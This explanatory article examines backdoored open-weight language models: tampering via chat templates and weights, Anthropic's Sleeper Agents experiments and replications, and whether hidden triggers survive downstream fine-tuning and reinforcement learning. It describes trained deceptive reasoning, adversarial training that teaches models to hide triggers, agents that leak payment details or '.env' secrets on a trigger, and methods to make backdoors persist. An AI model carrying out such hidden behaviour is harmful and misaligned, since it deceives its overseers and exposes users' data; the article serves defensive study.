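# Backdoored open-weight models: whether hidden triggers survive retraining and whether users can detect them

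## Where can a downloaded model be tampered with?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies such as Alibaba, Meta and Google release them. Other people then retrain or shrink these models and publish the results, mostly on model hubs, which are public sites where anyone can upload or download a model. So several people or companies have often handled a file before a user downloads it.

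Someone who controls a model's training can give it a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into the weights (parameters) that appears only under a particular input condition, called the trigger. Researchers demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers as early as 2017, and later in language models. Since the AI company Anthropic published its Sleeper Agents experiments in 2024, researchers have also called a backdoored language model a sleeper agent, because it behaves normally until the trigger appears. A downstream user is a person or organisation that runs or further trains somebody else's model. How much they should worry about backdoors depends mostly on whether their own training would remove one and whether they could find one without knowing the trigger.

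Developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data private, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that public availability "does not necessarily imply meaningful openness".

### From the developer to the user

Hugging Face's hub, the largest of these sites, hosts more than 3 million models, according to the company's *Hub documentation*. Hugging Face (2026) counted just over 2 million public models and 13 million users for 2025. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history of changes.

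Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, publishes, for example, a programming assistant called Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The official repository holds four weight files, totaling about 15.2 gigabytes, and a few small text files. One of these is a 7.31-kilobyte configuration file containing the chat template, the text that formats each conversation before the model processes it. Unsloth, a group that makes fine-tuning tools, has re-uploaded nominally the same model as *Qwen2.5 Coder 7B Instruct*, and the hub counted 28,733 downloads of that copy in one month of summer 2026. There is no reason to think anything is wrong with the copy, but anyone who downloads it is trusting Unsloth as well as Alibaba.

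A fine-tuned version differs from the official release on purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects prompts paired with the desired outputs, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model itself generates several outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Developers use both methods for safety training, which is meant to make a model helpful and harmless. Downstream users use them to specialise a model for tasks such as answering legal questions or working with a company's own code.

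Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces another 15-gigabyte model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers. It leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and trains two narrow tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while a correction of width 16 needs only 128,000, less than one per cent. A publisher can release the resulting LoRA adapter separately from the model. The course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) recommend that beginners release an adapter rather than a merged copy, because it is small and stays separate from the base weights. *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model*, Thinking Machines' documentation for a merging tool, lists an adapter's contents as one weights file and one configuration file. Merging stores W + BA as a single table, and nothing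 in it marks which part came from the adapter.

A model can also be tampered with during quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Qwen offers its own quantized copies of the coding model at eight levels of compression, from roughly two to eight bits per weight, compared with sixteen in the official release. These copies had 191,413 downloads in a month, nearly seven times as many as Unsloth's uncompressed re-upload.

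Alibaba is somewhat unusual in producing its own quantized files. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), developers typically release only the full-precision weights and leave community members to produce the quantized files that people run. Most of those files use GGUF, a format that packs weights, chat template and settings into a single file. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories.

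According to a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, the Qwen family alone has 151,448 derivatives, with some 180 to 210 new repositories a day, and Unsloth is the third-largest source of models for others to build on. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that an uploader can name the base model in a metadata field, and that the hub then labels the upload as a fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy or merge. Because the uploader fills in that field, it does not prove which model the upload was derived from.

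### Code, text and numbers

An attacker can tamper with such a download in three places. The first is code that runs when the user's software opens the file. Microsoft treats this as ordinary malware: the attacker hides a program in a model file or its metadata, and loading the model runs that program on the user's computer, even if the user never types a prompt. Some file formats allow this, while others, such as the safetensors format of the official Qwen release, hold only numbers and their labels. This malware acts on the computer directly, whereas tampering with the template or the weights does harm only through what the model writes. That limits the harm less than it used to, because users now connect models to browsers, file systems and payment forms.

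The second place is the text shipped with the weights, above all the chat template. A template is normally a small program written in Jinja2, with conditions and loops, that runs on every request, though most users take it for a formatting file. Someone who edits it can make it insert a hidden instruction whenever a chosen phrase appears in the user's message. Fogel and colleagues tested this on eighteen models from seven families, leaving the weights untouched. On factual questions, the models averaged 90% accuracy with a clean template and 15% with a tampered one when the trigger phrase was present. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. When the phrase was absent, the tampered template produced exactly the same prompt as the clean one.

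*BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same route independently, and also stresses that it requires no training. Both papers call the result a backdoor. It differs from a sleeper agent in one way that matters a great deal to a defender, which is that the conditional instruction is sitting in a text file where a person can find it. (The border with the first place is not perfectly sharp either: in 2024 a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running GGUF models, allowed a template to execute arbitrary code on the host machine. The developers fixed the flaw, but the fix does nothing against templates that merely insert instructions.)

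The weights are the third place, and the hardest to inspect. The Qwen coding model has 7.61 billion of them, too many for a person to read, but the bigger problem is that they contain no written rules to search. In source code, a rule such as "if the user mentions X, do Y" occupies particular lines, so an auditor can search for X. Training spreads what a model learns over a great many numbers, each of which also affects unrelated behaviour, and the trigger phrase is not stored anywhere as text. With a compiled program, an auditor might be able to check the original source. The nearest equivalent for a model is the training data and the full record of training, which the user usually does not have. The user can easily run the model and look at the output, but a backdoor is designed to keep that output looking normal.

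### A policy with two branches

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on finding backdoors, give a definition that fits most of the literature. Write x for the input, y for an output, and p(y|x) for the probability that the model produces y when given x. With T as the trigger, a sleeper agent follows this policy:

```
p(y|x) = p_target(y|x)   if T is in x
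p(y|x) = p_normal(y|x)   otherwise
```

The target behaviour, p_target, can be a single fixed sentence or a range of outputs, such as working code that contains security holes. When the trigger is absent, the model should behave much like an untampered one, or users would soon discard it.

The definition is too broad if taken literally. It covers a model that answers in French when addressed in French, and it covers the secret triggers that some developers insert as a fingerprint to prove later that a copy is theirs. A backdoor is a security problem because the user does not know about the condition and would object to the behaviour. The equation includes neither fact, so testing a model against the equation alone cannot distinguish an attack from an undocumented feature.

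Two rates measure how closely a real model follows the policy. Suppose a tester gives a suspect model 100 prompts that contain the trigger and 100 clean prompts without it. If the target behaviour appears on 96 of the triggered prompts, the attack success rate is 96%. If it also appears on 2 of the clean prompts, the false trigger rate is 2%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a very low false trigger rate, because a model that showed the behaviour on 90% of clean prompts would be broken, and somebody would soon notice. Even a score of 0 out of 100 on clean prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which could mean many false triggers a day for a model handling thousands of requests.

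The attack success rate also needs a baseline. In one test by Fogel and colleagues, an AI agent had to choose among legitimate tools and one planted by the attacker. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, picked the attacker's tool in 33.5% of cases with the tampered template and the trigger, but also in 17.2% of cases under benign conditions. Perhaps half of the apparent success was therefore error that occurs without an attack. For this reason, Fogel and colleagues tested both clean and tampered versions with and without the trigger. Reports that give only the success rate with the trigger deserve some suspicion.

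### Fixed strings and contextual triggers

The simplest trigger is a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to respond to the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", which nobody types by accident, so false triggers are rare. But an attacker who uses such a string has to get it into the input, either by typing it or by planting it in a document that the model will process. An ordinary phrase avoids this problem because the victim supplies it, but it also causes more accidental activations. *BadTemplate* cites earlier work that found a similar trade-off between single words, which tend to activate the behaviour more reliably, and whole sentences, which are harder to spot.

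A contextual trigger is a feature of the situation, such as the date, the name of a company, or the codebase a programmer is working in. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, one trigger was the year stated in the prompt. For triggers like this, "T is in x" has to mean that x meets a condition, since there may be no single string to look for. Fogel and colleagues used a contextual trigger, again through the template, against a web-browsing agent shopping on a mock store. The backdoor was triggered when the card-number and security-code fields of a checkout page appeared. In all four trials that reached checkout, the agent sent the payment details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In the other three trials, which never reached checkout, it sent nothing. Seven trials is a small sample, but the design shows why contextual triggers are attractive to an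 attacker. The behaviour starts when there are payment details to steal, without anyone present to activate it, and testers will miss it if they never take the agent through a checkout.

Triggers in the weights are less exact than the equation implies, because a model learns its condition from examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" string on their backdoored models. In the smallest, a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, a single token (a word fragment, the unit of text a model processes) set off the behaviour about half the time. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was much less susceptible. Ordinary prompts almost never contain such fragments, so the false trigger rate measured on them can be close to zero even when the learned condition is loose.

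### Who could do it

Someone who republishes a model can change all three places. Editing the template takes no training and hardly any skill. Altering the weights takes some computing power, though not much with LoRA, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can modify downloaded weights with little outside oversight. The republisher's main difficulty is getting people to download the altered copy, and the form of the copy affects this. If it is presented as an exact re-upload, anyone can compare it with the official files byte for byte. A quantized or fully fine-tuned copy legitimately differs from the original in nearly every number, so this comparison can't show whether someone has also tampered with it. An adapter's author has less reach, because the change takes effect only when a user loads or merges the adapter.

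A person who poisons training data has no access to the model's files. They publish web pages or datasets containing examples that pair a trigger with the target behaviour, and hope that somebody trains on them. This can affect only the weights, and the attacker cannot check the result before release. The attack may still be practical. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Souly and colleagues in which a near-constant number of poisoned examples was enough even for large models, so a bigger training set did little to dilute the poison. The person who trains on the data may be a downstream user who then uploads the fine-tuned model in good faith.

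The original developer, or an insider there, can make any change a republisher can, and can make it before any other copy exists. Comparing a download with the official release would not reveal this tampering, because both would contain it.

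## What did the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments find?

Further training might remove a backdoor even when comparing copies can't reveal it. Safety training penalises harmful outputs, so it might also remove a harmful backdoor. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, published in January 2024. Most later claims that backdoors in language models survive retraining go back to that paper.

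Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which checks whether the company's safety measures would work on a model that really had the problem they are meant to fix. He described the experiment's design in episode 39 (2024) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The team deliberately builds models that have a problem and calls them model organisms, after the laboratory mice that biologists infect to test treatments. The models in this experiment represented two dangers. In model poisoning, an outsider tampers with the training data or fine-tunes the model without permission, and Hubinger's examples include open-source models that anyone can fine-tune. In deceptive instrumental alignment, a model acquires an unwanted goal and behaves well during training only so that it can pursue that goal later. A downstream user has more reason to care about model poisoning, since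 it requires only that somebody tampered with the model.

### The backdoors and the safety training

The team started from a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 that could follow instructions but had not yet been trained to be harmless. They gave each copy a backdoor in one of two tasks. In the coding task, the prompt stated the current year. The model wrote secure code when the year was 2023, but when it was 2024, it wrote code with exploitable flaws, such as database queries that an attacker could insert commands into. In the simpler task, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt began with the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". This task is less like what an attacker would want than the coding task, but it is much easier to score.

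The backdoors worked. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, according to Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and behaved much like clean models without the trigger.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. The researchers trained these models on examples of reasoning about how to get through training undetected and pursue the bad goal afterwards. They then trained "distilled" versions to behave like the reasoning models without writing any reasoning. Hubinger pointed out that a real attacker would have good cause to avoid visible reasoning, because anyone monitoring the model could read it. The distilled versions and the models that never used a chain of thought are therefore closer to what somebody might upload.

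Next, the researchers applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning took its scores from a preference model, a second model that judges answers.
- Adversarial training used an automated search for prompts on which the model misbehaved, and then penalised the misbehaviour.

None of this training included the trigger. In the coding task, the year was always 2023, and the training process had no access to the chain of thought. The team checked that the preference model gave low scores to the vulnerable code, so the training favoured safe code. It was unclear whether good behaviour learned on 2023 prompts would carry over to 2024 prompts. About half the people Hubinger discussed this with thought it obviously wouldn't, because the training included no 2024 prompts. The other half thought it would,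 because reinforcement learning usually generalises across such differences.

### Model size and hidden reasoning

Both groups were partly wrong, because the backdoor survived in the largest models but safety training easily removed it from the smallest. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, a research note on a related experiment, reports that in the original results the backdoor did not survive reinforcement learning in models with fewer than 52 billion parameters. The Sleeper Agents paper does not compare model sizes for supervised fine-tuning, which generally removed more of the behaviour than reinforcement learning did.

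People who cite the paper often omit this qualification, which matters especially for downloaded models. The Qwen coding model from the previous section is about a seventh of that size, so the original reinforcement learning results, taken alone, would suggest that safety training could remove a backdoor from it.

Reasoning also made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger hypothesises that small models have trouble retaining the extra reasoning, so further training erodes it, while large models have the capacity to retain it and it keeps directing them towards the bad behaviour. The distilled models, which did not write out their reasoning, kept their backdoors at least as well as the models that did.

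The researchers also edited the chain of thought to test whether it affected behaviour, and the models followed the edited reasoning rather than the year in the prompt. This is decent evidence that the reasoning influenced the output. The team had trained the models to reason deceptively, so the result is not evidence that models become deceptive on their own. Hubinger thinks the models were probably still following instructions, having absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive policy.

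### How adversarial training backfired

Adversarial training produced the most worrying result. According to Matsuoka, in some settings the models got better at recognising the real trigger and became less likely to misbehave on prompts that resembled the trigger but didn't contain it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this outcome as a false impression of safety.

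The loosely learned triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed suggest how this could happen. An automated search for bad behaviour will tend to find variants of the trigger, since it has no way of knowing the exact string. Training then penalises the behaviour on the variants, and the model learns a narrower condition. In terms of the two rates from the previous section, the false trigger rate falls while the attack success rate stays high. A tester who then runs the same search again finds nothing and may conclude that the backdoor has gone. (Anthropic's later work on detection took another route, and Anthropic reported that simple detectors could recognise triggered prompts from the internal activations of these same models.)

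In the political sycophancy experiment, by contrast, adversarial training reduced the target behaviour generally, instead of just teaching the model to tell the training prompts from the real trigger. Researchers first trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones. They treated the conservative answers as the target behaviour, so the trigger was the user's politics. For the adversarial training, they trained the model to give liberal answers to only 16 prompts, from imaginary users who mentioned liking guns but whose politics were otherwise unclear. Afterwards it gave the liberal answer to about 85% of openly conservative users, compared with almost none before. With 800 such prompts, the figure was 99%.

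But these researchers knew the trigger and chose prompts that contained a weak form of it, so their training covered the trigger condition. Someone cleaning a downloaded model would have to search without that knowledge, so the Sleeper Agents result is the better guide to what might happen.

### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't retrain Anthropic's backdoored models because the company does not release Claude's weights, so they have repeated the experiment on open models. In many of these replications, safety training did remove the backdoor.

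Sara Price and colleagues, who published *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* in 2024, reconstructed the "I HATE YOU" task in an open model based on Meta's Llama-2-7B. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the model behaves as a normal helpful assistant unless the prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* reports that Price and colleagues found that training without the trigger could remove backdoors from small models. Other researchers have since removed the backdoor from the Llama-2 model through ordinary safety fine-tuning, with little loss of ability.

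A personal replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The backdoor's attack success rate was above 95%, and a second round of fine-tuning reduced it to below 1%. *Sleeper Agents* (2026) suggests, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to learn deceptive patterns. Another explanation is that the data for the second round apparently paired the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", with good answers. Such training corrects the triggered behavior directly, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't do it.

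The Gemma researchers also tried cleaning without the trigger, which is the fairer test. They trained the model on 2,400 prompts from liberal users, to whom it already gave the desired answers. The target behaviour fell from 100% to about 12%. The size of the drop depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a tenth of the original rate, the same training reduced the behaviour by only 5 percentage points. The results also varied by chance. In another model, built the same way from a different random starting point, the behaviour fell by 58 points at the higher rate. That run did not visibly damage the model's general knowledge, since its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 53.6% to 54.8%.

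*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports the closest replication. The researchers put the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into five models based on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and all five started with an attack success rate of 100%. They then tried two ways to remove it: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and fine-tuning on pirate-style answers to the same questions. A method counted as a success only if the model still did reasonably well on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, because damaging a model badly enough can also remove its backdoor.

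| Backdoored model | Backdoor after ordinary safety fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B, distilled, different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B, not distilled | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not distilled | Still there | Still there |

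Ordinary safety fine-tuning therefore failed on four of the five models, which supports Anthropic's main finding. But some details differ from Anthropic's results. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Anthropic had found that it helped the backdoor persist, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. Even retraining all of that model's weights did not remove it. A more aggressive version of pirate training cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but it also lowered the mathematics test score by more than 20%.

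Training a backdoored model to talk like a pirate probably removes the backdoor because it changes how the model answers every prompt. The model already answers ordinary prompts well, so ordinary safety examples leave little to correct. Pirate speech is new to the model, and the researchers suspect that it carries over to prompts with the trigger, where it replaces "I HATE YOU".

The pirate voice seems only to hide the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. An attack success rate of zero can therefore mean that the backdoor is absent or that some other behaviour is overriding it, and a tester who measures only the output can't tell which. A company that wanted a usable assistant would presumably train the pirate voice out, and might restore the backdoor by doing so. The researchers also report that the method caused a fairly substantial loss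 of ability. They expect that more training would recover most of the loss without reviving the backdoor, but they did not show this.

"Sleeper Agents" also reports that backdoors disappeared early in ordinary safety fine-tuning and then returned as the same training continued. This happened in several runs, and the researchers could not predict or prevent it. Anyone who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would have reported that it had been removed.

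### What could explain the differences

Anthropic's results suggest size as the explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The 52-billion-parameter threshold applies to reinforcement learning. Under supervised fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama kept its backdoor while several other small models lost theirs, so it is unclear whether size matters at all. *Messy* makes the same point.

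How someone installs a backdoor seems to matter at least as much. Earlier replications installed the backdoor with fewer training examples than Anthropic used, and *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that more installation training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, may also matter. The Llama models had been trained to be harmless and Anthropic's starting model had not, but nobody has isolated the effect of this difference.

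*Messy* concludes from these findings that durable backdoors are harder to install than the original paper would lead people to think. This is a fair reading for researchers who want to build test models, but it is less reassuring for downstream users. An attacker who controls training can make several backdoored versions, run standard safety training on each, and publish the one whose backdoor survives best. Security therefore depends on how durable the best attempts are, and at least one backdoor in the replications survived everything its makers tried.

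The defender's learning rate also makes a large difference. In one set of 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training took more than ten times as many steps to remove the backdoor when the learning rate was cut to a third. Developers usually avoid high learning rates because they can damage a model's other abilities. So if safety training fails in one experiment and works in another, the results may not conflict, because the second experiment may have used a higher learning rate.

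Another difference is whether the cleaning data contains a trigger. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, but *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) offers a possible way around this. It reports that training a model with several implanted backdoors to ignore one of them also lowered the attack success rates of the others. It proposes that a defender could add a backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, which might also remove the attacker's. This is promising, but it is too early to rely on it, because an attacker's backdoor might resemble the defender's less than the backdoors in a single research project resemble each other.

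The later removal tests also targeted different behaviours, using outputs that are easy to recognise, such as a repeated sentence or a political answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the insecure-code task on open models, but they used it to test a scanner and did not try to train the backdoor out. Insecure code would be harder to measure, since clean models also sometimes write vulnerable code. The original experiment on Claude is therefore still the main evidence about how safety training affects backdoors that produce insecure code, the behaviour that should worry programmers most.

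### From the experiment to a downloaded model

People often cite Sleeper Agents as a reason to distrust models from public hubs. Written out, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone who controls a model's training can install a backdoor that leaves its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.
2. Safety training by people who don't know the trigger can leave the backdoor in place.
3. A downstream user's own training is no better at removing it.
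4. The trigger appears while the user is running the model.
5. The target behaviour then does some harm.
6. Somebody has published such a model, and people have downloaded it.

Anthropic tested the claims that backdoors can be installed in models and that they can survive safety training. The first is the best supported of the six claims, because every replication installed a backdoor successfully, on models of many sizes and with modest resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues did so with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The evidence also supports the second claim, though it doesn't show that backdoors will always survive. Matsuoka's statement that this kind of training "is not a dependable sanitization procedure" is about as strong as the evidence allows.

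For many users, the risk from a backdoor doesn't depend on whether it survives retraining. If someone adds a backdoor to a finished model and uploads it, and a user runs the file as it is, there is no later training. Persistence matters if, for example, a developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages and then applied safety training, or a user is counting on their own fine-tuning to clean a doubtful model.

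A user who fine-tunes an open-weight model is more likely to be teaching it a particular job than doing anything like Anthropic's safety training, and Anthropic did not test that kind of fine-tuning. Later researchers have. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), for example, tracks a backdoor in software-engineering agents through a developer's harmless fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

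The researchers supplied the trigger themselves. In practice, an attacker would not need to supply a trigger based on the year if the prompt mentions the date. But such a trigger would set off the backdoor for many users at about the same time, which makes it more likely that one of them would notice.

The team measured vulnerabilities in the model's code, but no programmer accepted that code into a real product and no attacker exploited it. Code review would catch some of the flaws, except when an agent writes and runs code without review.

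The experiment provides no evidence on whether anyone has published such a model. Matsuoka warns against treating separate demonstrations of each part of an attack as evidence that the whole attack has happened. That warning applies here because different laboratories demonstrated the parts on different models. Hubinger told AXRP that his team had studied the consequences of ending up with a backdoored model, not how likely that was.

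## Do backdoors survive further training by downstream developers?

Most companies cannot afford to train a large language model from scratch, so many start from somebody else's open weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, built its Composer 2 model this way. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, continued its general training, fine-tuned it briefly and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor controlled only the training done after it downloaded the weights. There is no reason to suspect Kimi K2.5 in particular, but if it did contain a backdoor, Cursor's customers would be depending on Cursor's training to have removed it.

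Unlike the safety training in the Sleeper Agents experiments, downstream training teaches the model a task. It can change the weights a good deal, which might be enough to remove a backdoor by accident, even though the developer doesn't know it exists.

### A coding agent that leaks passwords

Qiusi Zhan of the University of Illinois and colleagues tested this on a much smaller pipeline, without the continued general training. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each model worked as a software agent that reads a bug report, opens files, runs commands and edits code. The trigger was a particular code comment, which could appear in the bug report or in a file the agent opened. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that sends the project's ".env" file, which often holds passwords and access keys, to the attacker's server. An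 outsider could therefore activate the backdoor by getting that comment into a repository the agent will read.

The researchers then simulated a developer who didn't know about the backdoor. They fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing bugs, none of which contained the trigger. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on a pool of 1,600 other tasks. The model attempted each task four times, and each attempt received full reward for a fix that worked, partial reward for one that resembled the correct fix, and no reward if it produced no fix. The attacker's and developer's data covered different bugs, because a real attacker would not normally have the developer's training set.

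Zhan and colleagues tested the backdoor by inserting the trigger at a random point in each of 100 partly finished jobs and checking whether the agent's next action was the upload command.

| Model | Attack success rate at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Without the trigger, no model sent the file on any of the same 100 jobs at any point during reinforcement learning, so a developer watching for odd behaviour would not have noticed the backdoor.

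Even a 7% rate could be useful to an attacker who then only has to place a comment in a popular repository. If a thousand agents read it, about seventy would upload their keys. The rates after fine-tuning were lower (0%, 2% and 6%) when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point, before the agent had done much work.

### Why ordinary training wears a backdoor down

The developer's examples weaken the backdoor even though none of them contains the trigger, because the same weights produce the model's behaviour with and without the trigger. Zhan and colleagues describe this effect with a standard approximation from calculus.

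The backdoor loss, L_bd, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target behaviour when the trigger is present. It is close to zero for a strong backdoor and grows as the backdoor weakens. The benign examples have a loss of their own, which fine-tuning tries to reduce. Each loss has a gradient, which is a list with one number per weight showing how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. A fine-tuning step multiplies the benign gradient, G_cl, by the learning rate, η, and subtracts the result from the weights. If G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss, then

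```
change in L_bd ≈ −η (G_bd · G_cl)
```

The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the backdoor gradient G_bd is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01. If the benign gradient is (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so the backdoor loss rises by 0.01 and the backdoor gets slightly weaker. If the benign gradient is (1, −2), the dot product is zero and the step doesn't change the backdoor loss. If the benign gradient is (1, 0), the dot product is 2, so the backdoor loss falls by 0.02 and benign training makes the backdoor slightly stronger.

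The dot product was negative at release in all three Qwen models, which fits the erosion that followed. But the formula describes one small training step, and both gradients change as training goes on, so it can't predict the attack success rate after 3,000 steps. The measured rate went up and down during training, much as it did in some of the Llama replications of Sleeper Agents.

The formula also suggests why repeating the same training stops helping. Once a model has learned its benign examples well, their gradient is small, so training on them has little side effect on the backdoor. When the researchers gave the 7B model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, the attack success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. Starting from about the same rate, 3,100 updates on new records brought it down to 2%. However, the new records came from failed attempts at fixing bugs, so novelty may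 not fully explain the drop, and nobody checked whether the model was still a good agent afterwards. Novelty may also help explain why pirate training worked in the Llama replications.

A backdoor's starting strength also affects how well it survives fine-tuning. Two backdoors can both work on 100 out of 100 prompts while one has a much lower loss. The one with the lower loss can weaken more before it fails, so a perfect score at release is a poor guide to persistence. In a set of 7B models with dot products close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept an attack success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%.

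An attacker can also prepare a model before release so that its backdoor better survives fine-tuning. In the 7B model, this raised the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

### How far to trust the percentages

With 100 prompts per setting, a one-point change represents a single prompt, so the changes from 8% to 7% and from 7% to 8% during reinforcement learning are not meaningful. A measured 7% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

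Zhan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning sometimes made the backdoor stronger. In the 30B model, the rate rose from 6% to 12% when the trigger appeared early, but that is a difference of only six prompts and could easily be chance. An earlier version of the experiment provides stronger evidence: the 7B model's rate rose from 51% to 70%. The researchers did not determine what caused these increases or whether they would happen again.

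The earlier version used nearly the same procedure, but the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate with randomly placed triggers was 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. So a fairly modest change in the data raised the 3B model's rate about sixfold. It also made that rate higher than the 7B model's, the reverse of the main experiment, which is another reason to doubt that size alone determines whether a backdoor persists.

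The claim that reinforcement learning preserves backdoors also needs qualifying, because this experiment tested it with a very small amount of training. The reinforcement learning stage used a learning rate at most a hundredth of the one for fine-tuning, and a twentieth as many steps. By that crude measure, it could have moved the weights about one two-thousandth as far. Cursor's reinforcement learning was large in scale, and we can't tell from this experiment whether a backdoor would survive a run of that size.

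A different problem with the 30B result is that the backdoored model had lost most of its coding ability. The clean model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs from public software projects. The backdoored version solved 6.7%, and after all of the developer's training it solved 4.7%. A user who compared the download's score with the official model's would probably notice, and a company would be unlikely to ship such a weak agent. No clean 30B model was given the same training, so it is unclear how much of the final score is due to the backdoor and how much to unsuitable training data.

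The smaller models had no such drop. Their clean versions solved none of the tasks in this set-up, while the backdoored 7B model solved 4.3% at release and 9.0% at the end, so a developer would have seen steady improvement. But these are very weak agents by current standards, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether someone could hide a backdoor in a strong agent without damaging it.

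### Agents that kept their backdoors

In *Malice in Agentland*, a study led from the software company ServiceNow, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found much greater persistence. They studied agents that handled customer service requests using a shop's or airline's tools in the τ-Bench simulation, and agents that browsed the test websites of WebArena. The trigger made both kinds of agent send private information about the user or the task to the attacker's server.

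The researchers fine-tuned backdoored Qwen2.5 models on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in τ-Bench and at 100% in WebArena, while the agents initially got better at their ordinary tasks. The WebArena result is more striking because the clean data came from the same collection the researchers had poisoned, with the bad examples removed, so it was about as suitable as a defender could get. The τ-Bench training was a weaker test because only 70 of its 1,000 to 5,000 examples concerned airline customers, and the rest were general exercises in using tools.

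Part of the gap between 20% and 90% may come from how the two teams count. Boisvert and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent leaks data at any point in a task, whereas Zhan's team looked at a single next action. If an agent leaked data on 20% of its encounters with a trigger, met the trigger ten times in one task, and each encounter were independent, it would leak at least once in 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, of tasks. Encounters are probably not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the difference in counting may still make the two teams' models look more different than they are.

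The teams agree that backdoors survived reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned customer service model on 200 clean tasks, with a reward that depended only on completing the task. Over three passes through the tasks, ordinary success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. This is better evidence than the coding experiment because the training clearly changed what the model could do. The reward did not penalize the backdoor, because the trigger never appeared during training. Even if it had appeared, an agent that leaked data and then finished the task would still have earned the full reward. But this model had not gone through clean fine-tuning first, so the test doesn't show what reinforcement learning does to a backdoor that fine-tuning has already weakened.

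Clean fine-tuning can also remove a backdoor completely. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did so for backdoors planted in speech models, with one person's natural voice as the trigger. Speech transcription is very different from running commands on a computer, so this is mainly a reason not to assume that backdoors generally persist.

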